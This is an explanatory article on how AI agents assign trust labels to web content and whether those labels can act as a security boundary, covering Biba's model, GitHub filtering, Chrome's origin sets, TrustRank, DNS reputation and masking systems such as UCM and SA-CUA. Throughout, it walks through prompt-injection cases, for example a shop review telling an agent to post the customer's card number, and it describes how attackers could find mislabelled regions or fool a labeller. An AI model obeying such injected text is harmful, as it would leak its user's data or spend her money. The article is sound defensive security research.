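# Automatic trust ratings for content: how models assign them and whether they can serve as a security boundary

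## What a trust rating is and what a security boundary must do

A trust rating is a label or score that determines how much a piece of content may influence what a computer system does. The idea is decades old. For example, operating systems keep ordinary programs away from the system's core, and browsers keep one website's code away from another's data. The idea has become newly important because of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools, a browser or a whole computer. An agent reads web pages and emails from strangers and then acts with its owner's money and passwords, so something has to determine which of that content may influence its actions.

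*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual agent as a loop. A program sends the conversation so far to the model, which replies with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back, until the model gives a final answer. At each turn the program flattens the conversation into a single string of text, so the user's instructions and a stranger's web page reach the model together.

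### An order for a bow tie

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy a well-reviewed bow tie from an online shop. The page holds the shop's own buttons, some customer reviews and an advertisement from an outside company. One review contains a sentence telling the agent to reply to it with the customer's card number. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) uses a shop like this to explain its defence for web agents.

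The sentence in the review is a prompt injection, text that an attacker places in content so that a model which reads it follows the attacker's instructions. This attacker has no access to the agent, only a customer account that she uses to write a review. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. In SQL injection, an older attack, text from a web form ran as a database command. Programmers could fix this by sending commands and data separately, because a database engine handles the two differently. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it, with no built-in division between instructions to follow and text to read. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix.

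An injection can also work without changing which action the agent chooses. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing an action from finding the right spot on the screen. An agent could choose to click "Add to cart" but click an advertisement drawn to resemble that button.

A sensible trust rating for this page is high for the shop's buttons and low for the reviews and the advertisement. Access rules use such a rating as an integrity label, often with just two values, trusted and untrusted. A labeller can make two kinds of error. False trust means rating untrusted content as trusted. If this happens to the review, it passes as the shop's own text, and the agent may act on the request for the card number. Rating trusted content as untrusted is called false distrust. In this example, the system disables "Add to cart" and the customer can't buy the bow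 tie.

Villa and Tan treat the two errors as unequal. They compare the page elements that their labeller lets through with those that a human expert would let through. Letting through too many weakens security, while letting through too few only makes the agent less useful. This is right for a single page but less so for a whole product, because an over-cautious system often falls back on asking the user. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) allows for this fallback. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) predicted that people who were frequently asked for approval would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Too much false distrust can therefore make users careless about the approvals that were supposed to catch false trust.

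### Authorship, hostility and truth

An integrity label indicates only who could have written or altered a text. Discussions of trust often confuse this with whether the text is hostile or whether it is true. An honest review that praises the tie's silk is harmless and true, but it is untrusted because anybody with an account could have written something else in the same place. The shop's own description of the tie is trusted because the shop controls it, even though the description may be exaggerated.

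Nikolić and colleagues treat content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it. This includes users' posts and material the owner fetches from elsewhere, such as listings from other sellers. The researchers acknowledge that this test assumes an honest owner, so their guarantee does not cover a shop that sets out to rob its visitors.

Detectors are models that read content and judge whether it contains an attack. When a detector finds nothing wrong with a review, the review still comes from the same author. A system that then promotes the review to "trusted" is using a judgment about the text in place of one about who wrote it, and it now depends on the detector having missed nothing.

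Whether content is true is a separate question. If a customer asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, reviews are supposed to influence which tie the agent buys, so a fake review can affect the choice without exceeding that permission. Villa and Tan set fake reviews aside as a platform moderation problem that existed long before web agents. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out a lot, because a customer whose agent has a flawless rating system can still end up with a bad bow tie.

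### The Biba model

The standard rules for using integrity labels are named after K. J. Biba, who wrote *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the MITRE report for the United States Air Force that introduced them. Military computing had concentrated on keeping secrets from leaking out, but Biba was concerned with bad information getting in and corrupting the programs that rely on it. By his definition, a subsystem has integrity if it can be trusted to adhere to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one.

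The model has subjects, which are active programs, and objects, which are stores of information. Each has an integrity level; write *i*(*x*) for the level of *x*. The strict version of the policy has two main rules:

- A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*). It may not read anything less trusted than itself.
- A subject *s* may modify an object *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*). It may not write to anything more trusted than itself.

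A further rule stops a subject from calling on a subject of higher level. Together, the two main rules prevent information from reaching a place more trusted than where it started. If information travels from object *o*₁ through subject *s*₁ to object *o*₂, the reading rule requires *i*(*s*₁) ≤ *i*(*o*₁) and the writing rule requires *i*(*o*₂) ≤ *i*(*s*₁), so *i*(*o*₂) ≤ *i*(*o*₁). The same holds for a chain of any length.

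In the bow tie shop, a single agent cannot read the reviews and place the order without breaking one of the two rules. The agent acts for the customer and can spend her money, so its level is high. The injected review is a low object, so the agent breaks the reading rule when it reads it. The writing rule offers no protection after that, because a high-level agent is allowed to use the customer's account. If the agent had a low level instead, it could read all the reviews, but pressing "Add to cart" would break the writing rule.

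Biba also considered two softer policies, and agents now use versions of both. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read less trusted content, but its own level then drops to that of the content. An agent could read the reviews but would then lose the right to buy. MITRE's report calls this "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of objects it needs and recover only by being restarted. Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES, tries to avoid this by hiding untrusted text before it lowers the agent's level. The ring policy restricts only modification, not reading, so each program is responsible for checking what it reads. An ordinary agent with a list of permitted actions is in much the same position, with a language model responsible for the checking.

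Willison's 2023 essay proposes splitting the agent in two so that it can both read untrusted content and act. A planner chooses the actions, holds the tools and sees only trusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. It can write freely, for instance to summarise an e-mail, but a controller, which is an ordinary program, keeps that text from the planner. The controller stores each untrusted text, including the quarantined model's output, in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Willison allows one exception, for output that software can check, such as a category from a fixed list. Nikolić and colleagues apply the design to web pages and build on that exception, so their quarantined model normally returns only restricted answers. Their system replaces untrusted text such as reviews with labelled placeholders before the planner sees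 the page. The planner can ask about a placeholder if it also fixes the type of the answer: yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a set list. The answer to "Do the reviewers like the silk one?" can then be "yes", but it can't include a request to post a card number.

Strictly speaking, even that "yes" is low-integrity information flowing to a higher level, so the design makes a narrow exception to Biba's rules, which an attacker can exploit. Nikolić and colleagues assume that whoever controls the text a model reads can control its output completely. Under that assumption, whoever wrote the review can choose the answer. The attacker may get the agent to buy a worse bow tie, but cannot get it to open the account settings unless the planner had already made that step depend on the answer. Choudhary and colleagues therefore require the planner to fix what it will ask and what it may do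 with the reply before any untrusted content comes in.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, one careless feature can leak untrusted text to the planner, and it doesn't protect users if an attacker persuades them to copy the text across by hand. In 2025 he welcomed Google DeepMind's CaMeL, partly because it repaired a flaw in his design. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and checks where data may go at each step.

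### What makes something a security boundary

Microsoft has to distinguish boundaries from useful obstacles in order to decide which flaws in Windows to patch. Its published criteria define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The wall between the Windows kernel and ordinary programs is one. So is the browser rule that keeps one website out of another's data. If someone finds a way across and the flaw is serious enough, Microsoft intends to fix it. Other features count only as defence in depth, for example the pop-up that asks for consent before a system-wide change. They make attacks harder but have limits by design, and by default Microsoft does not issue a patch when someone gets round them. Nor does a component become a boundary by being useful: Microsoft has to name it as one. (Some security engineers prefer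 "trust boundary" for the same idea, as in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*)

A security boundary is a guarantee that must hold even against an attacker who knows how it works. Choudhary and colleagues allow their attacker to know the architecture, the model's instructions and any defence, and to adapt her content as the agent responds. Villa and Tan allow for attackers who target the labelling step itself, revising their text over many rounds.

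Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a labeller will hold up against attackers. Suppose a labeller judges 99 reviews in 100 correctly on a test set. Ordinary customers don't look for reviews it gets wrong, so that figure is a fair guide to its accuracy on their reviews. An attacker does look for them, and once she has found a kind of review that the labeller gets wrong, she can post that kind every time. Willison raised the same worry about systems that would approve low-risk actions automatically, because attackers specialise in statistical edge cases.

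Much of what companies deploy against prompt injection lowers risk without meeting this standard. Microsoft (2025) describes its protection as defence in depth, which combines probabilistic measures, such as detectors and hardened instructions to the model, with deterministic ones that block known routes for stealing data. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Measures that only lower risk can still be worth having, but a designer who gives an agent the customer's card because a detector usually works is treating the detector as a security boundary when it isn't one.

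A security boundary based on trust ratings needs solid enforcement, which is achievable, and correct labels, which are harder to get. Biba's report sets three requirements for the mechanism that enforces the rules: every access passes through it, no unauthorised party can tamper with it, and one can prove that it applies the policy faithfully. Ordinary code can aim to meet all three. But MITRE's report concedes that the strict policy protects information only to the extent that somebody has assigned the integrity levels properly. Recent work also depends on correct labels. Choudhary and colleagues assume that all attacker-controlled content carries the untrusted label, and Nikolić and colleagues need a correct label on every element of the page. Their proofs may be sound, but they don't cover a page on which even one review has the wrong label.

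### Why systems infer labels

Biba left the assignment of levels to an authority outside the computer, and some tools now do something close to this. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) describes a version of GitHub's connector for agents that labels its own results. It marks files and issues from public code repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This choice is debatable, since a private repository may hold text that a colleague pasted in from anywhere. But a tool's developers know where its output comes from, and they can set a label once for all users.

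A web page comes with no such declaration. Content from the shop, its reviewers and an advertiser appears on the same screen. The agent's commands do not help either. Villa and Tan observe that the same click command might complete the purchase, answer the attacker's review or open the advertisement. The agent can tell which only from the page, and the attacker wrote part of it.

Site owners could mark the untrusted regions themselves. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed only 15 to 30 selectors per site, which are short patterns that each pick out a type of page element. This would take a large company perhaps an afternoon. But every site an agent might visit would need labelling, and relabelling when its layout changed, and Villa and Tan judge that manual annotation does not scale. Software therefore has to infer the labels. However, a labelling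 model that reads the whole page also reads any injection in it and may obey it, so the model is exposed to the same attack the labels are meant to stop.

The inference can draw on four kinds of signal. Source is where the content came from. It is often enough to identify an advertisement, which may load from another company's server, but not to distinguish reviews from buttons when the shop's server delivers both. Position is where the content sits in the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of nested elements from which a browser draws the page. A review usually sits below a heading such as "Reviews", inside a container that the shop's programmers built for it. Wording is the text itself, which a detector can search for signs of an attack. History is the past conduct of whoever supplied the content, such as a reviewer's earlier posts.

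These signals differ in how much the attacker controls them, and for a security boundary that matters more than how well they predict on ordinary pages. The attacker in the bow tie shop chooses every word of her review and can post honest reviews for a year beforehand, but on a well-built site she cannot choose the container the review appears in.

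## Rating content by its source

The attacker in the bow tie shop has to post her review from a customer's account, so source is a natural first signal for a trust rating. A program can often look up the source without reading the content, so injected text can't affect the result. But one source usually covers a lot of content. Rating a site or an account as trusted means trusting everything that comes from it, including text its owner never wrote.

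### GitHub's integrity levels

Programmers develop software together on GitHub, where strangers can report faults, comment and propose changes through "pull requests". An agent that helps run a project reads all of this. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that decides which items reach the agent, based on the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has vetted the item. The filter ignores wording because attackers learn to rephrase whatever a text filter blocks.

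| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| merged | Pull requests that a maintainer has merged, and code on the project's main branch |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| none | Content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history |
| blocked | Content from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

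A maintainer sets a minimum level for each agent. When the agent requests data, a component called a guard labels every item in the response. A separate program, the reference monitor, then compares the labels with the minimum and removes any item below it. This is Biba's reading rule, enforced by withholding content. The reference monitor treats labels as meaningless tags, so GitHub can add another data source by writing a new guard without changing the enforcement code.

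The right minimum rating depends on the agent's job. GitHub Next recommends "merged" for agents that review code and "approved" for agents that update documentation. An agent that sorts incoming fault reports has to read strangers' text, so the suggested minimum is "unapproved". Anyone who has had one harmless change accepted meets that minimum, so the filter gives the least protection to the agent that reads the most text from outsiders.

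Maintainers can override the levels. They can list trusted users and bots, whose content then counts as approved, or raise the level of a single issue or pull request by attaching an approval label. They can also enable emoji reactions, so that a maintainer's thumbs-up raises a comment to "approved" and a thumbs-down caps it at a chosen level, by default "none". The author's relationship to the project sets the starting level, which the trust lists, labels and positive reactions can only raise. Disapproval overrides all of those, so it prevails when two maintainers disagree about a comment, and a block overrides everything. This order is sensible, but if a project enables the heart reaction, a maintainer who only means to be polite may raise a comment's level by accident.

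### Which sites Chrome's agent may use

A browser agent visits sites that have no maintainers to vouch for each author. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's answer, Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly a website's address. For each task, the design keeps one set of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type.

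Chrome's main model, Gemini, reads web pages as it chooses each action, so Parker treats it as inherently vulnerable to injection. If Gemini proposes a new origin, a gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. For navigation, the gate is a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. Ordinary code also checks any web address the main model composes and allows only known public addresses. Otherwise an injected agent could leak private data by putting it in a made-up address.

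In the bow tie shop, an advertisement in a frame from another company's server would fall outside the sets, so the browser would withhold it from the model. The malicious review would get through because it comes from the shop's own origin. It could cause trouble inside the shop but should not be able to send the agent to the customer's bank. The sets limit how far an attack can spread, but they don't rate the text on a page the gate has let in.

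Parker reports that Google's first version left out part of the design and tracked only the origins on which the agent could act, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, also says that Chrome limits agents to origins relevant to the task, but does not mention the separate read-only set. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrates the theft of data across sites in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and identifies the preconditions for that attack in Chrome with Gemini, if an injection succeeds. This is a reason not to treat the published design as a finished boundary, although the paper does not show a working attack on Chrome.

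### Spreading trust along links

Neither GitHub's rules nor Chrome's gate assesses whether an unfamiliar website is honest. Search engines needed a way to do this twenty years ago, when spammers were building pages to climb the rankings. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a method that relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A person checks a small set of "seed" pages, and an algorithm then passes trust from the good ones along their links.

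The score of a page *p* is

*t*(*p*) = α · Σ *t*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α) · *d*(*p*)

The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and ω(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, so each page divides its trust equally among the pages it links to. For a good seed, *d*(*p*) is 1 divided by the number of good seeds. For every other page, it is zero. The constant α, which the researchers set to 0.85, makes trust fade with distance from the good seeds.

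In a chain of three pages, a university (the only seed) links to a cycling club, which links to a bicycle shop. Nobody links to the university, so its score is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15. The club gets 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and the shop gets 0.85 × 0.1275, or about 0.108. Relative to the university, the scores are 1, 0.85 and 0.72. If the club's page had ten links instead of one, the shop would receive only a tenth as much. But the shop's score would be the same if the shop were a fraud whose owner had posted the link on the club's message board.

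Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They examined 1,250 candidate seeds by hand and kept 178, each run by an identifiable institution. The first author then judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites, of which 748 were usable. The team sorted sites by score into 20 groups. Under PageRank, which measures a page's importance from its links without hand-checked seeds, almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest group were spam, while TrustRank's top five groups contained virtually none.

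That's a good result for a search engine, which mainly has to keep spam off the first page of results, but it's less reassuring for an integrity label. In TrustRank's eleventh group, 31% of the usable sites were spam, so the label's safety would depend heavily on the cutoff. More than a third of all sites scored zero because they had no incoming links, so the label would wrongly mark many honest sites as untrusted.

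Spammers also had ways to attract trust. Some published a useful resource, such as copies of Unix manuals, and hid links to their spam in its pages, so that honest people who linked to the manuals passed trust to the spam. Others copied an entire web directory. When the researchers first ranked candidate seeds by how much of the web could be reached from them, many of these copies appeared near the top of the list.

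### Learning what a bad domain looks like

TrustRank needs links, and a domain registered yesterday to control hijacked computers has none. In *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS* (2010), Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues looked instead at how people run their domains. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. Criminals often move between names and addresses to escape blocklists, which leaves a pattern in DNS records.

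The Notos system computes 41 features for each domain. Eighteen describe the network, such as how many countries and organisations the domain's addresses have belonged to. Seventeen describe the other names that have shared those networks, since a company's names tend to resemble one another while a spammer's often look random. The last six count links to known malicious activity, such as blocklisted addresses near the domain's own and malicious programs that contacted the domain. Notos groups similar domains, and a classifier trained on known good and bad examples turns the results into a score between 0 and 1.

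The researchers collected DNS records from networks that included an internet provider with 1.4 million users. Their main test set contained 9,530 known bad domains and used the 500 most popular websites as good ones. They trained Notos on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every tenth. Notos caught 96.8% of the bad records, a false trust rate of 3.2%, and wrongly flagged 0.38% of the good ones, which is its false distrust rate.

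However, Google and Amazon are easy to tell from a criminal's throwaway domain. When Antonakakis and colleagues used the 100,000 most popular sites as their good examples, false trust rose to 19.4% and false distrust to 0.6%. Some of the added error may come from the list itself, because about 5% of those sites had appeared on a blocklist at some point. Still, the system did worse on moderately popular sites, which are the ones an agent most needs rated.

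In a separate test, the team trained Notos on data up to 31 July 2009 and gave it the next day's traffic. It assigned low scores to 10,294 domains, 77.6% of which appeared on public blocklists within 60 days. The researchers could not determine the status of the rest. They also found that Notos penalised honest businesses whose hosting company had criminal customers, and that it could not accurately rate domains with very little history. They recommended using the score as one input to a spam filter, not on its own.

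None of these tests included an attacker trying to fool the system, but *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems* (Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues, 2024) did. The researchers built a reference model from features such systems commonly use, and attacked both it and a leading security company's product. Getting malicious domains past the product took about US$10 and two weeks. The reported success rate was 100%, but the test covered few of the company's decisions, so the low price is more informative.

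Much of the weakness came from signs of popularity, which attackers can easily fake. Removing those features from the reference model stopped that attack but raised false distrust from 1.3% to 7.0% and false trust on ordinary malicious domains from 0.9% to 5.3%. A defender who removes the evidence attackers can fake therefore also loses some of the best evidence about other sites. Galloway and colleagues found that attackers could also get an innocent site flagged as malicious.

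Browsers and mail systems still rely on this kind of reputation, usually as one layer among several. Chrome scans pages in real time with Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning about dangerous sites, and runs a model on the user's device to detect scams. Security companies sell DNS reputation scores, and specialised blocklists such as Nordspam and Invaluement list domains associated with spam. Human analysts often review the automated results. These services mainly identify bad sources. A domain's absence from a blocklist means only that nobody has caught it yet, so it is a poor reason to label the domain's content trusted.

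### Language models as judges of news outlets

Language models are trained on a lot of text about well-known publishers, so a designer might ask a model which ones to trust. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer examined such ratings in *Accuracy and political bias of news source credibility ratings by large language models*. A credibility rating is an assessment of an outlet's journalism and not an integrity label, but an agent that relied on a model to rate its sources would depend on much the same ability.

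Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) the homepage text of 2,302 English-language news sites. They asked each model to classify every site as reliable or unreliable, without defining the terms, and compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini classified 33% of those as unreliable.

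For 977 of the sites, Loru and colleagues also compared the models with Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service. Agreement was above 90% for outlets with high or low credibility. There was no such consensus on medium-credibility outlets. GPT-4o mini called 75% of them unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini split them almost evenly. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models were substantially more likely to reject right-leaning ones than centrist or left-leaning ones. An agent that relied on these ratings would therefore wrongly distrust mainly right-leaning outlets.

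These are respectable scores for models that are now two years old, and newer ones may do better. But they measure average agreement with experts across existing outlets. As with the shop's reviews, an attacker needs only one outlet that the model wrongly rates as reliable, and here she can create it herself. She would also have some idea of how to do so, because the models read text that the outlet controls, and they often cited factual reporting and a neutral tone when explaining their "reliable" verdicts. She could easily try a neutral tone, though such explanations may not reveal what drove the verdicts.

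An attacker can also use another source's name. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, associate particular news brands with different levels of credibility. The study covers only eight outlets, but it warns that someone could exploit a source's identity to make untrustworthy content look credible, or to suppress content. Even if a model agreed with NewsGuard about every outlet, its outlet ratings wouldn't show whether to trust the reader comments under a good newspaper's article, or the newspaper's site just after someone hacked it.

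### When the source is good and the content is not

Many large, reputable sites exist to publish what their users write. Nikolić and colleagues cite an estimate that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic, and suggest that a browser could keep a list of trusted ones. Such a list is a practical way to decide which site owners to trust, but it doesn't show which users' posts to trust. TrustRank's evaluators had a similar problem in 2004, when they had to discard 22 hosts of personal web pages because so many people wrote on them that no single rating fitted. The solution is to rate something smaller than a site. GitHub, for example, can rate each comment because it knows which account posted it. An outside agent that visits a shop's site usually lacks such records and has to work out from the page's structure which parts strangers wrote.

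Rating by account fails when somebody steals the account. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will still label comments from it "approved". The attacker could also use the maintainer's reactions to promote comments from other accounts. Setting the minimum to "merged" helps if the project requires a second person to review every change, since one stolen account is then not enough. Once the maintainers notice the theft, they can block the account, which overrides all its privileges. Until then, the protection has to come from limits on the agent itself. GitHub's agents run behind a network firewall, in a sandbox and with restricted outputs, which limits the harm a bad comment can do if it reaches them.

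If a domain's owner stops paying, the registration lapses and somebody else can buy the name, a problem that Lever and others studied in 2016. The buyer inherits the domain's reputation. Links from universities still point to the address, so TrustRank would go on passing trust to it, and Notos gives a domain credit for past as well as present association with legitimate services. Gyöngyi and colleagues reduced this risk for their seeds by choosing sites backed by established institutions, which were less likely to deteriorate. A more general countermeasure is to attach reputation to a period of ownership instead of a name. When a new owner registers a lapsed domain, its rating should return to "unknown", and anyone who keeps a list of trusted domains should check it again. Honest buyers would also have to build a reputation from nothing, which seems acceptable.

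A sender can imitate a trusted source by using a similar domain name. In 2009, Notos detected malicious domains including g00glee.cn, with zeros for the letter *o*, and adobe-updating-service.cn. Chrome's critic reads no page content, but it could still face this trick because it judges a proposed site partly by its address, which the site's owner chose. Mail systems can use a standard called DMARC to check that a message comes from the domain it names. But DMARC doesn't protect against similar names, and Galloway and colleagues note that anyone can set it up for their own domain for free. A message sent from a lookalike domain can therefore pass the check.

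Testing can show whether a model notices the difference, and the next section covers a lookalike-sender test on Claude Sonnet 5. A safer design uses ordinary code to compare the sender's full, authenticated address, character by character, with the addresses the user has already accepted, and treats every other sender as untrusted. A genuine supplier who writes from a new address will fail this comparison, and the user will have to add the address by hand, preferably after phoning the supplier on a number that did not come from the e-mail.

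## Rating page regions from layout, without reading the text

The attacker in the bow tie shop writes every word of her review, but the shop's programmers chose the container it appears in. A labelling model can rate the review by that container alone. To keep the review from influencing the model, a program first deletes all the text on the page and leaves only its skeleton: the tags, the class names that programmers give to page elements, and the way the elements nest. From a block called "customer-review", the model can tell that a customer wrote whatever belongs there. It never sees the words, so they can't persuade it that they came from the shop. (In Prismata, Villa and colleagues let their labeller read a little of the text, which changes the risks.)

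Deleting the text prevents attacks that rely on its wording, but the model can still misread the page's layout even when no one is trying to fool it. An attacker can then look for places where it makes these mistakes.

### How Untrusted Content Masking works

Nikolić and colleagues designed their system, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), mainly for site owners who mark the untrusted parts of their own pages. For sites whose owners haven't done this, they have a language model write the labels:

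1. A program opens the page in a browser and waits until the site's scripts have filled in the content.
2. The program removes what a visitor would read. It replaces a title with a note of its length, such as 79 characters. It also blanks out image descriptions, file names and the parts of link addresses that users can write, and it deletes scripts and style sheets.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the skeleton with a short description of the site, and writes selectors for the regions that outsiders fill. In two further rounds, it gets its own list back with the question of what it has missed.
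4. The browser hides every element that matches a selector and shows the agent a labelled placeholder instead. A script does the same for untrusted elements that the site adds later.

A selector describes a type of element, so one that hides today's reviews also hides the ones that customers post tomorrow.

The attacker still has a little influence over the skeleton, because she decides how long her review is and may be able to add a heading or a list if the shop allows formatting. Neither gives her much room to make an argument. A site that let users set class names in their own posts would be more worrying, because class names remain after the text is stripped. Under UCM, the owner is responsible for preventing tricks that let a user's text break out of its region.

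The model relies heavily on a short description of the site. For Booking.com, the researchers tell it that property owners and guests supply the listings, descriptions, photos and reviews, so it only has to find where these appear. An agent visiting an unfamiliar shop would need a similar description, and taking it from the page's own text would defeat the purpose of rating the page without reading that text.

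### How much the labeller misses

Nikolić and colleagues compared the model's selectors with ones they wrote by hand for three sites. They grouped page elements by tag and class name, so that all comments of one kind count as one group, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Site | Untrusted and masked | Trusted but masked | Untrusted but visible | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
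| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

The three middle columns are the published figures, given as shares of all groups that either the researchers or the model marked as untrusted. That total includes trusted groups that the model masked by mistake, which makes false trust look rarer than it is. The last column gives the miss rate, which is the share of untrusted groups that the model marked as trusted. For Booking.com, that is 5.8 / (78.4 + 5.8), or about 6.9%.

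Most class names on Booking.com are meaningless strings, so the model had to rely on a few descriptive tags and the general layout. A miss rate of 6.9% is impressive under those conditions.

The scoring is lenient. If the researchers had marked a container and the model marked only an element inside it, they counted this as correct because they reasoned that the same text would be masked. That is true only if the inner element holds all the untrusted text. If the reviewer's display name is elsewhere in the container, it stays visible, and an attacker can write an injection into it.

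An attacker needs only one of the missed groups. UCM's code is public, so she could run the labeller on GitLab, see which user-written regions stay visible, and post there. The selectors apply to every page with the same layout, so one miss could expose agents across the site.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) raises a different problem. Many pages run scripts from other companies, and these scripts can write directly into the page. On a shop's page, what they write counts as the shop's own content unless a label or a cue in the markup shows otherwise. On the pages crawled for the study, browsers' standard way of attributing content missed 58.7% of third-party elements. That is an error rate for browsers, not for UCM, but it suggests that layout often doesn't show who supplied an element. The study's remedy is to have the browser record which script created or changed each element, which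 requires no language model.

### What one wrong label costs

Nikolić and colleagues also tested what happens to an agent when a single label is wrong. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent on WASP, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in a working copy of GitLab. WASP's original attacks no longer succeeded against recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. They gave the agent a task that required reading the fault report containing the injection, replaced the report's suspicious title with an ordinary one, and had another model revise the attacks for up to five rounds, using the agent's reasoning as feedback.

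Without a defence, 17% (± 8) of the attacks succeeded. WASP's own defence, which adds protective wording to the agent's prompt, reduced this to 8% (± 8). With UCM and correct labels, no attack succeeded. When the researchers labelled one element as trusted, the description containing the injection, 6% (± 5) of the attacks succeeded.

The agent saw the injection in full, so the 6% is not evidence that UCM was still mostly working. The researchers suspect that the agent often resisted because its instructions still warned it about malicious web content. They say that one wrong label reduces UCM's protection to roughly that of a defensive prompt. WASP also has only 12 attack goals, so each is worth about 8 percentage points, and the difference between 6% and 8% is not meaningful.

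The researchers also didn't try to find the strongest possible attack. They describe the rates for the undefended agent and for the defensive prompt as lower bounds, and the same reasoning applies to the 6%. The zero follows from the design and doesn't depend on how well the attacker writes, because text that never reaches the agent can't instruct it. This no longer holds if the attacker finds even one exposed region.

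Even when the labels are correct, an attacker can influence the agent through the quarantined model's answers. Suppose a user asks her agent to invite a colleague to her project "dotfiles" on GitLab. UCM hides the project names from the agent, so it asks the quarantined model about each project in turn whether it is called "dotfiles". An attacker who controls one of the names and gets the model to answer a false "yes" can make the agent invite the colleague to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering.

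### Masking everything first

UCM starts with a visible page and hides whatever its selectors match. SA-CUA, the system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), instead starts by blacking out all the content on the screen and uncovers only what a rule marks as trusted. Menus and toolbars that belong to the browser or to a desktop program stay visible throughout.

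Suppose the bow tie shop redesigns its site and renames its containers. UCM's selectors for reviews no longer match anything, so the agent sees the reviews, and nobody may notice until one contains an injection. SA-CUA's rule for the shop's menu also stops matching, but here the agent can no longer see the menu. The customer can't buy her tie and will probably complain. If nobody updates a rule, a system that distrusts by default therefore produces false distrust, which is visible and fairly harmless, instead of the false trust that comes from trusting by default.

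SA-CUA needs a definition of what to hide. Seip and colleagues call a region user-generated if anyone except the operator can change what appears there, regardless of who wrote the words. A timestamp on a post is user-generated, because the user chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it is not. The number of open issues in a project is also user-generated, because anyone can open another one.

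This definition is broader than UCM's and covers a lot of content that could never carry an instruction. The researchers chose it because people and models can apply it consistently. Judging whether an attacker could fit an injection into a region is harder than it looks. For example, GitHub restricts reactions to eight emojis, while GitLab accepts custom ones that an attacker could manipulate.

SA-CUA reads the screen through the accessibility tree, the description of on-screen elements that computers provide for screen readers. This lets it label desktop programs as well as websites. The tree is often wrong. Booking.com hides its visible price from the tree and puts a copy elsewhere, and Amazon's tree places a grid of products under a legal disclaimer. SA-CUA keeps anything missing from the tree black. If it trusted content by default, gaps like these could expose untrusted content.

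### How SA-CUA writes and prunes its rules

A language model proposes the rules in advance, in four calls:

1. It learns only the site's address and category, and describes who runs the site and where users can add content.
2. It receives the skeleton, with every text replaced by its length, and proposes regions to trust. A rule names a container by its role, identifier or class, and covers everything inside. On Stack Overflow, for instance, one rule trusts the navigation bar at the top. A rule can also list exceptions, for containers that mix the site's buttons with users' posts.
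3. It sees how many elements each rule covers and revises the set, dropping rules that are too broad or match nothing.
4. It reads the actual text in each region that a rule would trust, and checks that the operator wrote all of it. If not, the rule goes.

The last call, the note audit, breaks the principle of not reading the text. Seip and colleagues consider this safe because the audit can only remove rules, so no text on the page can gain trust through it. That is correct, but an attacker could still try to write text that makes the audit keep a bad rule. In their test, the rules proposed by GPT-5.6-Luna exposed six untrusted pieces of free text before the audit and none after it. An attacker who completely defeated the audit would have kept all six exposed, and she needs only one. Another drawback is that the audit raised the share of trusted elements that SA-CUA masks from 55% to 62%.

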